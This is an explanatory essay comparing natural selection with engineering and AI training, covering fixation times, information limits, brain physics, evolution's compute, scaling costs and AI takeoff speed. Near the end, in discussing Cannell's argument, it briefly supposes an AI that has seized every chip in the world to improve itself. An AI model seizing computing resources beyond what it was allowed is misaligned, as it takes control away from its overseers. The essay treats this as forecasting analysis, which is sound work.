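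Suppose carriers have 1 + *s* times as many offspring as everyone else, so *s* is 0.03 for a 3% advantage. Let *P* be the chance that a single carrier's line of descendants lasts. In a population of constant size, the carrier passes the mutation to 1 + *s* offspring on average, and each of them starts a line with the same chance *P*. Adding up these chances counts some cases twice, because two lines may both last, so we subtract a small correction:

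*P ≈ (1 + s)P − P<sup>2</sup> ÷ 2*

This gives *P* ≈ 2*s*, so a mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of fixation. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The Probability of Fixation of a Slightly Advantageous Allele* shows that for small advantages, the chance also depends on how much family size varies. In a species where a few lucky individuals produce most of the young, the chance is lower than 2*s*.

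If the mutation survives, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about 1 + *s* per generation. In a population of *N*, the ratio has to rise from about 1 to *N* to about *N* to 1, which is a factor of *N*<sup>2</sup>. The time this takes is

*generations to fixation ≈ 2 ln(N) ÷ s*

With a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, it comes to 875 generations, or about 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) gives this example and calls 3% a large advantage for a mutation. Smaller ones take much longer:

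| Advantage | Chance of fixation | Generations to fixation (*N* = 500,000) | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 525 | 13,000 |
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,600 | 66,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26,000 | 660,000 |

The population may also have to wait for the mutation to appear. Yudkowsky assumes one copying error per 100 million DNA bases per generation, so in a population of a million, a particular mutation appears about once in a hundred generations. If it has a 6% chance of fixation each time, the average wait for one that succeeds is about 1,700 generations, nearly twice the 920 generations it then takes to spread.

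Natural selection hardly acts on very small improvements. According to a University of Utah lecture, when population size (*N*) times a variant's advantage (*s*) is below 1, chance decides what happens to the variant almost as if it had no effect. In a population of 10,000, this applies to any advantage below 0.01%. An engineer who can repeat a test often enough can keep improvements of about that size, and a thousand improvements of 0.01% would compound to more than 10%.

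Selection is often faster than these figures suggest, because thousands of mutations can spread at the same time and most populations already contain plenty of variation for selection to act on. Kawecki's fruit flies became better learners in about two dozen generations, probably without any new mutations. Selection also takes less time in species with short generations. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes go through 875 generations in 12 days. The fixation formulas are therefore most useful for estimating how long a slow-breeding animal takes to acquire something new.

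### How much information can selection store?

Selection also adds information to the genome, and biologists have tried to estimate how quickly. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each position in DNA holds one of four bases, so it can store two bits, and the three billion positions in the human genome can store at most six billion bits.

In 1957 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued that replacing a gene variant takes many deaths, because animals with the old variant have to die or fail to breed for a better one to take over. He calculated that the number of deaths needed is often about 30 times the size of the population, however strong the selection is. If a species can sustain losing an extra 10% of each generation, it can replace one variant every 300 generations.

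In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Motoo Kimura (1961) used this kind of cost to calculate how many bits of genetic information natural selection accumulates. His figures imply about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that the ancestors of today's higher animals had gained around 10<sup>8</sup> bits (about 12 megabytes, the size of a few photographs) since the Cambrian period began about 500 million years ago.

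Counting survivors gives a similar limit. If two parents have 16 young and only two survive, selection has halved the number of young three times, which can add at most three bits of information. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) used this argument, but he later added that a simple simulation of a sexually reproducing population did not match his result.

Sex is one reason the early limits were too strict. The physicist David MacKay modelled evolution and found that a population gains about one bit per generation from mutation alone. If parents mix their genes, the gain can be on the order of √*G* bits, where *G* is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation. Mixing combines useful variants from different families in one animal, so selection can favour many of them at once. However, MacKay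 assumed that each variant adds the same amount to fitness regardless of the animal's other genes, which is rarely true. Grant and Flake's *Solutions to the Cost-of-Selection Dilemma* (1974) had already described other realistic ways around Haldane's limit, including particular population structures and some interactions between genes.

The most general limit comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how much selection changes the likely outcome of evolution compared with chance alone. If evolution would produce the same base at some position every time it was rerun, that position holds two bits. If the base would be random each time, it holds none. The limit is

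*bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C*

where *N* is the population size and *C* measures how much fitness varies between individuals. The value of *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. This limit is *N* times higher than the early ones, but a population can approach it only if selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection uses up much of the variation in fitness on making a variant spread faster, which adds nothing to the final result.

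For an effective population of 10,000 and a modest *C* of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, or about one 75-character line of plain text every 25 years. At that rate, a million generations could specify 10% of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely, because some selection was probably strong and changes in the environment may have reversed earlier gains.

Selection may also get stuck long before it reaches any speed limit. Peck and Waxman (2025) illustrate this in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* with a standard model in which a population starts with a random genome and keeps any mutation that raises fitness. Evolution stops at a local optimum, a design that any single change would make worse.

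If genes don't affect each other, the population always reaches the best possible genome, which means changing about three-quarters of all positions. If every position affects every other, evolution stops after about ln(3*L* − 1) useful mutations, where *L* is the number of positions. For a bacterium with five million positions, that is only about 17 mutations. Real genomes are somewhere in between, because only some genes interact with each other.

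At that point, any single mutation would reduce fitness, so the genome would look finely tuned, even though selection had chosen only 17 of its five million bases. If biologists found that nearly every mutation in brain genes did harm, they could therefore conclude only that no single mutation led to a much better brain, not that such brains were impossible or even hard to design.

### What can engineers do that selection can't?

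Engineers can prepare for changes they haven't made yet. For example, a programmer can write code that does nothing until next week's code uses it. But a mutation that is useful only in combination with a later one gives no advantage in the meantime, and will usually disappear by chance.

Engineers can also go through designs that don't work on the way to one that does. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, suggest the human appendix as an example of how evolution can get stuck because it can't do this. Before surgery and antibiotics, appendicitis often killed people, so having no appendix might have been an advantage. But people with genes for a smaller appendix seem to get appendicitis more often. Selection would therefore oppose each step towards losing the organ, while a surgeon can remove it all at once.

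When several changes depend on each other, selection has to make them more or less in sequence. Yudkowsky gives the example of a variant B that gives a 5% advantage only to animals that also have variant A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, so a new copy of B has a 0.1% chance of reaching fixation, which means spreading to the whole population. Once everyone has A, the chance is 10%. A structure with many such parts can therefore take millions of years to evolve, while a programmer can write a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. The sequence isn't strict, because B can start to spread before A reaches fixation. When half the population has A, a new copy of B already has a 5% chance of fixation.

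Selection also acts on many traits at once, and the same gene often affects several of them. One variant of the *APOE* gene, called ε4, increases the risk of Alzheimer's disease but makes childhood diarrhoea less common. The variant could persist because surviving childhood matters more for fitness than staying healthy in old age. Engineers can often separate such functions or ignore one of them. For example, they can design a program to prove theorems without also making it resist infections.

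Animal species almost never copy each other's designs. If snakes evolve a better venom, foxes don't get it, whereas a programmer can publish code for everyone to use. There are important exceptions outside the animal kingdom. Bacteria often exchange genes, and plants inherited their ability to photosynthesise from bacteria that their ancestors had engulfed. But a primate can't copy the densely packed neurons of a parrot, however useful they might be.

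Natural selection can reach a design only if every stage along the way works. Of its differences from engineering, this one probably matters most for forecasting AI, because it could have made good brain designs look rare even if engineers can reach them directly.

### Why might an evolved trait be improvable?

Bostrom and Sandberg's test for human enhancements, which asks why people have not already evolved to be that way, accepts three kinds of answer.

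A change that would once have reduced fitness could be useful today because conditions have changed. A newborn's brain uses about 60% of the baby's energy, and a larger brain would have needed even more at a time when food was scarce. Food is now plentiful in many countries, and a caesarean can deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal.

A trait may also be missing because evolution had no way to produce it. Evolution was unlikely to give any animal diamond teeth or silicon chips, because living cells can't assemble those materials. It can also get stuck with a design that small changes would make worse, as may have happened with the appendix. Or it may not have had enough time. The ability to digest milk as an adult has spread over the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, but only about 35% of adults worldwide have it.

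People also want things that selection does not reward. Contraceptives are useful to people who want to plan their families, but selection would hardly favour an easy way to avoid having children. Similarly, someone may value a talent for mathematics whether or not it leads to more descendants.

Not every enhancement passes the test. Stimulants such as modafinil let people sleep less, but scientists don't fully understand the functions of sleep, so sleeping less could do hidden harm. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that using a new material isn't enough to pass if evolution could have achieved the same effect another way.

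Machine intelligence passes the test easily, because data centres get far more power than any animal could, their chips contain structures that cells can't build, and customers pay for useful work whether or not it increases anyone's reproductive fitness. But this only makes improvement plausible, and we can't use it to estimate how much research the improvement would take.

### What is evolution good at?

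Evolution has run far more trials than any engineer could. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have lived on Earth. Each was a test of a slightly different design against real weather, predators and diseases.

AI developers would have to pay for the computing needed to simulate such an environment, and they could not afford a perfectly accurate simulation. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that anyone would need one, because a series of gradually harder reasoning problems might select for intelligence much more efficiently than a simulated forest. That seems likely for abstract reasoning, but a robot trained only in a simplified world may fail when it encounters something the designers left out.

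Testing in the real world also tends to produce robust designs. An animal builds itself from a single cell, repairs many of its injuries and keeps working when it is infected or short of food. Engineers still can't build a machine the size of a butterfly that makes copies of itself.

The most important difference is that selection works without anyone understanding the design, while planning ahead helps only if the planner knows roughly what a change will do. Doctors have always had goals and foresight, yet Bostrom and colleagues mention a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900. Engineers have the largest advantage over selection when they understand what they are changing. This weakens the comparison with AI, because developers only partly understand their own systems.

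### Is AI training more like evolution or engineering?

AI developers choose a large language model's architecture, its training data and a way of scoring its output, but they don't write most of what is inside it. A computer adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, each of which tends to improve the score. Training resembles natural selection in that it works by small steps, without foresight and without anyone deciding what each part should do. Developers therefore have to run experiments on the finished model to find out how it works.

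But each step in training an AI model uses much more information than a step of natural selection. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the score. A single step can therefore adjust 70 billion parameters, each in the direction that should help. When an animal dies young, its death doesn't show which of its genes contributed, so a gene's effect on survival can only emerge from many births and deaths over many generations.

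Training is a blind search, but developers use foresight to set it up and supervise it. They can stop a run that is going badly, go back to a saved version, change the training data or adopt a method that a competitor has published.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this analogy matches up the wrong things. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the full range of problems that people can.) Evolution slowly searched for the brain's learning methods, and each brain then used those methods to learn during its lifetime. To build AI in the same way, developers would need an automated search that designs learning algorithms with little human help. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely because each candidate algorithm would need a whole "lifetime" of training before anyone could score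 it, and people are already good at designing learning algorithms. In his version of the analogy, the code that people write corresponds to the genome, and training corresponds to one lifetime of learning.

Language models fit this description fairly well, since people designed their architectures and training methods. If Byrnes is right, the fixation formulas have little bearing on AI progress, because developers can put a better algorithm into their next system without waiting for it to spread through a population. His objection doesn't affect the narrower comparison between training and selection as blind processes that can both produce abilities and tendencies nobody planned.

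Some systems now automate part of the outer search by combining language models with evolutionary search. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs.

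The mutations in these systems aren't random. The language model has learned from a lot of code, so it can change several dependent parts at once and try ideas from other fields. FunSearch typically needed millions of proposals for a problem, while AlphaEvolve, which uses stronger models, needed thousands. The two systems differ in other ways, but this suggests that better proposals can replace many trials. AlphaEvolve did worse when its developers removed the evolutionary part, so selection still helped.

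This kind of search works best when a computer can score each attempt quickly. Checking a method of multiplying matrices takes very little time, but finding out whether a new architecture improves a large language model can require an expensive training run. Byrnes's point about cost therefore still applies to the designs that would matter most for takeoff, unless small experiments predict the results of large ones well enough.

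### How much computation did evolution use?

Another way to compare evolution with AI development is to estimate how much computation each has used. Shulman and Bostrom start with the number of neurons alive at any time. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects with 10<sup>5</sup> neurons each would have 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, and they multiply this by ten to allow for all other animals. Simulating a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second with a very simple model and up to about 10<sup>10</sup> with a very detailed one. Models that treat groups of neurons together might need as few as one operation per neuron per second.

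Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running everything a billion times faster than in life:

*low estimate: 10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 1 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>34</sup> operations per second*

*high estimate: 10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second*

The high estimate matches the one Shulman and Bostrom published, but their low estimate was 10<sup>31</sup>, a thousand times less than their inputs imply. This looks like an arithmetic slip, because 10<sup>31</sup> would be right only if each neuron performed one operation every 17 minutes.

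A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the corrected range is 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> operations in total. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated about 10<sup>41</sup> in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Her estimate is close to the low end of the range, but this is only weak confirmation because both calculations assume that all the world's nervous systems together perform roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second. Neither includes the computation needed to simulate bodies or an environment.

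Training runs are tiny by comparison. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Michael Parekh's *AI: AI Loops 101* (2026) reports a newer New York Times estimate of nearly 10<sup>27</sup> for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Leading models can be trained with less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used no more than 10<sup>26</sup>, though a reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

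| | Total operations | Compared with a run of 10<sup>27</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain over about 30 years (Cotra) | 10<sup>24</sup> | A thousandth |
| Largest training runs of 2026 | About 10<sup>27</sup> | The same |
| Evolution of nervous systems (Cotra) | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> times |
| The same, one operation per neuron per second | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> times |
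| The same, simple neuron models | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> times |
| The same, very detailed neuron models | 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> times |

Even the smallest estimate of the computation evolution used, 10<sup>41</sup> operations, is a hundred trillion times as large as the biggest training runs. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, a single run would match the estimate in about 20 years. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold per year. If training runs grew only that fast, it would take about 27 years. Growth may well slow long before then.

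Developers didn't need to close this gap to build systems that can write software and discuss almost any subject. Evolution's total computation is therefore a very loose upper limit on what intelligence requires. Nearly all of the computation in these estimates went into insects and other small animals finding food, escaping predators and mating, and selection for greater intelligence was only a small part of evolution.

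Language models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced and whose knowledge had built up through culture. Engineers started with those results, so the gap doesn't mean they are a hundred trillion times as efficient as evolution. The figures for training runs also leave out earlier experiments and failed attempts, though these probably account for only a small part of the gap.

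Byrnes's version of the analogy suggests comparing a training run with a human lifetime instead. By Cotra's estimate, the largest runs use about a thousand times as much computation as a brain does in 30 years. On that comparison, current AI systems need more computation than people to learn what they know, so better learning algorithms might still save a lot of computation. But we can't work out from either total how quickly anyone could find them.

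## Which limits on brains also apply to computers?

Brains and computers both need energy, give off heat and take time to move information, so some limits on brains apply to any physical machine. Other limits apply only to animals, because they have to be born, find food and stay alive.

### Limits that come from having a body

A newborn's head has to fit through the birth canal, but the human brain at birth is only a little over a quarter of its adult size. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, thinks adult brains could become larger without a radical change in how babies develop before and around birth.

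Nothing like the birth canal limits the size of a data centre. The largest training runs of 2026 use about 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about brains and computer hardware, put the peak speed of a high-end AI chip at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). If such chips achieve 40% of that in practice, a run of 100 days (8.6 million seconds) needs

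*10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 8.6 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 290,000 chips*

Newer chips are faster, so a company would need fewer of them.

Energy limits both brains and data centres, but data centres can get far more of it. Great apes use about 9% of their calories on their brains and may have to forage for eight hours a day, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. A human brain runs on about 15 watts. If each of the 290,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling and other equipment, the run needs about 400 megawatts, as much as 27 million human brains. A company can buy that much power from one large power station.

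Animals also die, and their young have to learn nearly everything again. Cannell puts a person's training at about a billion seconds, or 32 years, of experience, and estimates that the brain stores about 10 terabytes. A computer could copy that much data in 13 minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, and the copy can outlast the original chips.

### Limits that come from physics

Thinner axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, would let a brain fit more connections into the same space, but below a certain width they become too noisy. Axons carry electrical pulses by opening protein gates called ion channels, and random heat motion sometimes opens these gates too. In a very thin axon, a few accidental openings can start a false pulse.

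Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, simulated how reliably pulses travel along squid and rodent axons. Below a diameter of about 0.1 micrometres, false pulses became so frequent that they disrupted communication. The average axon linking nearby cortical neurons is about 0.3 micrometres wide, so evolution had little room left to shrink it. In a squid-type axon 0.2 micrometres wide, false pulses appeared about once a second. Each pulse carried 3.5 bits of information at its starting point and 2.6 bits two millimetres further on.

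The rest of the neuron can't shrink much either. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* reports that simulated compartments less than 5 micrometres across fired by accident more than ten times a second and had too little room for the mitochondria needed to power them.

Transistors are noisy too, but they can be much smaller. According to Scientific American, a single stray atom can make a transistor unpredictable at a width of about 10 nanometres, a tenth of the limit for axons. Engineers can also make a switch more reliable by using more energy. By Cannell's estimates, a switch that uses 0.1 electronvolts of energy goes wrong about 1% of the time, but one that uses 1 electronvolt goes wrong once in 10<sup>25</sup> uses. At that error rate, a chip that switches 10<sup>19</sup> times a second would make about one error every 12 days.

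Heat is a smaller problem for brains than noise. Karbowski (2009), in *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, calculated that the brain would overheat only if its axons were at most 0.026 micrometres wide, well below the width at which noise ruins the signal. Blood carries heat away from deep inside the brain, so temperature there hardly depends on brain size.

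Heat limits computers more tightly than brains. A human brain gives off about 250 watts per square metre of its outer surface. A chip that turns 700 watts into heat over 8 square centimetres gives off almost 900,000 watts per square metre. This is one reason engineers build processors as thin, flat sheets with large cooling systems and can't simply stack them into a solid block.

#### Speed and wiring

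Signals travel much more slowly in brains than in computers. A bare axon one micrometre wide carries them at 2.3 metres per second, and the fastest insulated axons reach about 100. Doubling an axon's width makes its signals only about 40% faster, and it doubles the axon's energy use and quadruples its volume. Signals in computer wires travel at roughly half the speed of light, more than a million times as fast as in the fastest axons.

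Distance limits computers too, because their processors, like their signals, are about a million times as fast as the brain's. A signal can cross about 10 cm of brain in the shortest time between two pulses of a neuron, and about 15 cm of wire in one tick of a one-gigahertz chip. Crossing a data centre 300 metres wide takes about 2,000 ticks. A data centre is therefore much larger than a brain relative to the speed of its parts, so its designers have to keep most communication local.

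Large brains do the same. If every one of *U* units had a separate connection to every other, the brain would need

*U × (U − 1)*

connections, so ten times as many units would need about a hundred times as many. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compared 14 primate species whose brains differed up to 350-fold in size. Larger brains had sparser long-range connections, and signals had to take longer routes.

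Wiring takes up a larger share of bigger primate brains. White matter, which consists mostly of long-distance axons, makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's. Hofman projects that it would fill half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. He expects processing capacity to peak at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, between two and three times the human size. He also cites a separate model in which the best size is about twice the present human size, and the human brain performs only 20 to 30% below the best possible level.

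These ceilings are less firm than they look. Hofman gets the figure of 3,500 cubic centimetres by extending the primate trend to the size at which the parts of the brain outside the cortex start to shrink, which is only an indirect sign of how well the brain would work. On the same trend, those parts would disappear at about 8,750 cubic centimetres, yet the largest sperm whale brains are at least that big. So other mammals evidently follow different rules. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel found that white matter grows much faster with the number of cortical neurons in rodents than in primates (*Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, 2013). Laughlin told Scientific American that he expects diminishing returns from larger brains, not a hard limit (*The Limits of Intelligence*).

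The wiring problem also applies to computers, because chips have to exchange data. But engineers can use optical fibre, add layers of switches or rearrange the whole network, whereas evolution could only modify brains that already worked.

### How fast do the costs rise?

In Shulman's example of a short-lived small mammal, a childhood ten times as long cuts the number that reach maturity by a factor of 512. By contrast, he told Patel, a developer pays only about ten times as much for ten times as much training compute.

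What offsets this is that each further gain in performance takes a multiple of the previous compute. In Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, developers can reduce only the loss above the fixed 1.69. Each time they use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, which takes a hundred times the compute, this reducible loss falls by about half:

| Reducible loss | Operations | Cost of computing | Training text (tokens) |
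|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $0.6 million | 1.4 trillion |
| 0.12 | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $60 million | 14 trillion |
| 0.06 | 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | $6 billion | 140 trillion |
| 0.03 | 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> | $600 billion | 1,400 trillion |

The costs assume the same chips as before, rented at $1.50 an hour. Better chips and algorithms would lower them. Halving the loss may also improve some abilities far more than others. But the table shows that progress is expensive even when cost rises only in proportion to compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for leading language models, each new row takes about three years. Improvement is then steady while compute keeps growing at that rate, and slows when that growth slows.

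An animal faces both problems at once. It probably also needs multiples of its previous experience for each further gain, and it has to stay alive while it collects them. Shulman used the same scaling results to argue that a brain the size of a human's should ideally have many millions of years of education. The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their best-known model on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses counts as a parameter and a person takes in five words a second, then

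*20 × 10<sup>14</sup> ÷ 5 = 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> seconds ≈ 13 million years*

The exact number means little, since people learn from far more than words and a brain may follow a different scaling law. Shulman also thinks brains learn more efficiently than current AI systems. Still, early death plausibly kept most animals from learning as much as their brains allowed.

### Is the brain already near the limit of efficiency?

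In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell argues that physics makes a very sudden takeoff unlikely. If brains use a million times as much energy as they need to, the hardware running a brain-level AI could still become a million times more efficient. But if brains are already close to the practical limit of efficiency, engineers will use up most of the possible improvement just to match them.

Cannell thinks the brain's energy efficiency is within about a factor of ten of the limit for ordinary computers, whereas Yudkowsky had put the brain at about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Cannell's estimate starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy a computer must lose as heat when it erases one bit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. He argues that reliable switches need up to 1 electronvolt, and that a wire loses about that much for every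 nanometre a bit travels. He estimates that the brain's wiring and synapses would each need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and that the brain uses about 10 watts.

A writer using the name DaemonicSigil disputed this in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. A machine can use a lot of energy to store a bit reliably and recover most of it afterwards, so it has to lose only the 0.02 electronvolts. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally needs less than 0.32 electronvolts in principle, whereas Cannell estimated about 6,000 for analogue multiplication. There is also no minimum energy needed to move a bit. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, can carry its data any distance without using energy.

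Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit as heat, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. Machines that recover the energy might never be practical. His reply is fair, but it changes his claim from one about the laws of physics to one about what engineers will manage to build.

Cannell's estimate for wires was also challenged in a prize contest that he helped to fund. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a calculation that 100 metres of ordinary coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than the 10 femtojoules he had treated as a lower bound. The example shows that the bound isn't a law of nature, but not that tiny wires could do as well, because such a cable is far too thick to put on a chip. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk in support of Cannell's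 view, became much more sceptical of it.

Even if Cannell is right about the brain, it is efficient only under constraints that engineers don't share. A brain has to grow from living cells, fit inside a head and run on what one animal can eat. A machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would need 15 kilowatts, which costs $1.50 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If it worked as well as a skilled person, many companies would pay that. Engineers can also use more energy to gain speed. Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine could run a thousand times faster than a brain on about 10 kilowatts.

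Cannell's argument is strongest against the scenario he addressed, in which an AI becomes vastly more capable within days on the chips it already has. In 2023 he counted fewer than a million high-end AI chips worldwide, together capable of about 10<sup>26</sup> operations a day. He estimated that training a human-level system would take 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that each further level would take about ten times more. At the top of that range, even an AI that had seized every chip would need more than a week to get one level higher.

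These numbers are already out of date. If the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since then, it is now about 36 times as large, and the same step would take about seven hours on all of it. With a more realistic 1% of the world's chips, it would take four weeks. An overnight leap still looks unlikely without much better software, but a leap within months looks plausible.

Cannell's case is weakest on software. He thinks improvements of many orders of magnitude are unlikely because evolution found similar solutions in many lineages and AI researchers rediscovered them. But those lineages may all have got stuck at similar local optima, so these similarities don't show that nothing much better exists. Cannell accepts that this part of his argument is "softer and less quantitative". He also expects AI to transform the world, through mostly smooth progress that ends in a singularity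 around 2048.

### What limits larger AI systems?

Electric power is the closest equivalent to an animal's food supply. With the chips in the earlier calculation, a training run ten times larger than today's largest would need about 4 gigawatts for 100 days. A run a hundred times larger would need 40 gigawatts, more than Britain uses on average. More efficient chips would reduce these figures, and developers can spread a run over several sites or a longer time. But power stations and grid connections take years to build, so the electricity supply could slow growth well before the world runs short of energy.

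Chip production is harder to expand quickly because a few companies dominate it. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading chips and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The 290,000 chips in the example are a little under 1% of the world's estimated 36 million AI chips, a figure based on Cannell's count and later growth. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year while total capacity grows only 3.3-fold, one run would need all of the world's AI chips in about 12 years. Growth in the largest runs would have to slow long before then.

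Money could run out sooner. At $1.50 per chip-hour, a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations costs about $1 billion in computing alone. Shulman said in 2023 that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling about every two years, or growing 1.4-fold a year. Fivefold growth in training compute then requires spending to grow about

*5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.5-fold a year*

The cost of a $1 billion run would grow to more than $40 billion in three years and more than $500 billion in five. Investors might pay $40 billion if earlier systems had earned enough, but few institutions of any kind could pay $500 billion.

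Training at the scale in the last row of the scaling table would require 1,400 trillion tokens, roughly as many words as 100,000 people take in over their lifetimes, by Cannell's estimate. Much of the text on the internet is also repetitive. Data may still be less of a limit than these facts suggest, because Shulman expected developers to get around the shortage by having AI systems write their own exercises, such as programming problems with automatic tests. This works well where a computer can check the answer, but it is less clear how well it works for judgement or taste, where mistakes in the generated data are harder to catch.

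Chips also need fast links to memory and to each other. Cannell calculated that a graphics chip of 2021 could perform about as many operations per second as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store a brain. Reading 10<sup>15</sup> bits of stored connections across 3 cm of wire takes about 3,000 joules, so doing it a hundred times a second would use 300 kilowatts. A brain avoids this transfer because its synapses both store and process information.

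Developers can reduce the number of parameter reads per conversation by reading each parameter once and using it for many conversations at the same time. Cannell estimates that a thousand chips that together held one brain-sized model could run about a thousand copies of it at once. Slow links therefore make it easier to run many copies than to make one copy think much faster.

### Do companies divide compute as animals divide energy?

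An AI company has to divide its chips between training new models, running experiments and serving customers, much as an animal has to divide its energy between its brain, its gut and its young. The company does best when one more chip would be equally valuable in each use, just as an animal does best when a little more energy would be equally valuable to its brain and its immune system. Serving customers brings in money now, as foraging brings in food, while training and experiments, like growth, bring benefits later.

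In the short run, AI companies face a tradeoff fairly similar to the one between brain and gut. New chips take time to arrive, so using more compute for experiments leaves less for customers. This tradeoff could also hold back AI systems that do research. But a company can move chips from customers to training overnight, while Kotrschal's guppies took generations of selection to evolve larger brains and smaller guts.

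There is also a limit to how much training compute a company can gain by reallocating its chips. If it uses 30% of its compute for training and moves the rest there too, its training compute grows 3.3-fold, but it has none left to serve customers. The world's AI computing capacity grows by the same factor in a year.

The energy supply for AI can grow much faster than the energy supply for brains did. The human lineage took millions of years to raise its energy use above that of other apes. A company that expects its next model to be profitable can raise money, order chips and build another data centre before the model exists. Young animals also receive energy in advance, but only as much as their parents can find, whereas a company can draw on the savings of millions of people. It can keep doing so only while investors expect the next system to earn back its cost.

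## How fast could AI speed up its own development, and does evolution help to predict it?

AI companies can also improve their systems by having AI do some of the research, and evolution had nothing like this. Hominins who became cleverer made better tools and passed on more knowledge, but they could not use these to redesign their neurons or speed up natural selection. Yudkowsky points out that selection worked in much the same way throughout the evolution of mammals, with no change as fundamental as the origin of sex. Farming, science and computers later brought large gains, but people still could not enlarge their brains or speed them up.

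Yudkowsky bases his case for a fast takeoff on this difference. Suppose that each unit of design work adds one unit of intelligence, however intelligent the system already is. Natural selection does the same amount of work in every period, but an AI system that designs its own improvements does more work as it becomes more intelligent:

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
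| Intelligence under steady outside selection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Intelligence when it sets the amount of design work | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1,024 |

The problem is equally hard in both rows. Yudkowsky thinks the hominin record looks like the first row, or slightly steeper, and expects something like the second row once AI systems do the work.

He therefore predicts a "bottleneck or breakthrough". An AI system left to improve itself will either stall because it is too weak to find worthwhile changes, or be capable enough to keep improving faster and faster. Some systems could improve slowly and steadily, but he expects few of them, and they would be moving towards the same rapid improvement.

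The range of possibilities between stalling and explosive growth may be wider than he thinks. If intelligence grew only with the square root of total design work, a self-improving system would gain the same amount in every period, without stalling or speeding up. So the prediction depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which the fossil record isn't enough to determine.

### Hanson's forecast from past growth

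Robin Hanson, who began debating Yudkowsky in 2008, distrusts arguments about the inner workings of minds that nobody has built. He prefers to extend trends that people have measured. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took estimates of world economic output going back two million years and found that three periods of steady exponential growth fit them well. He put the growth of animal brains before them as a fourth:

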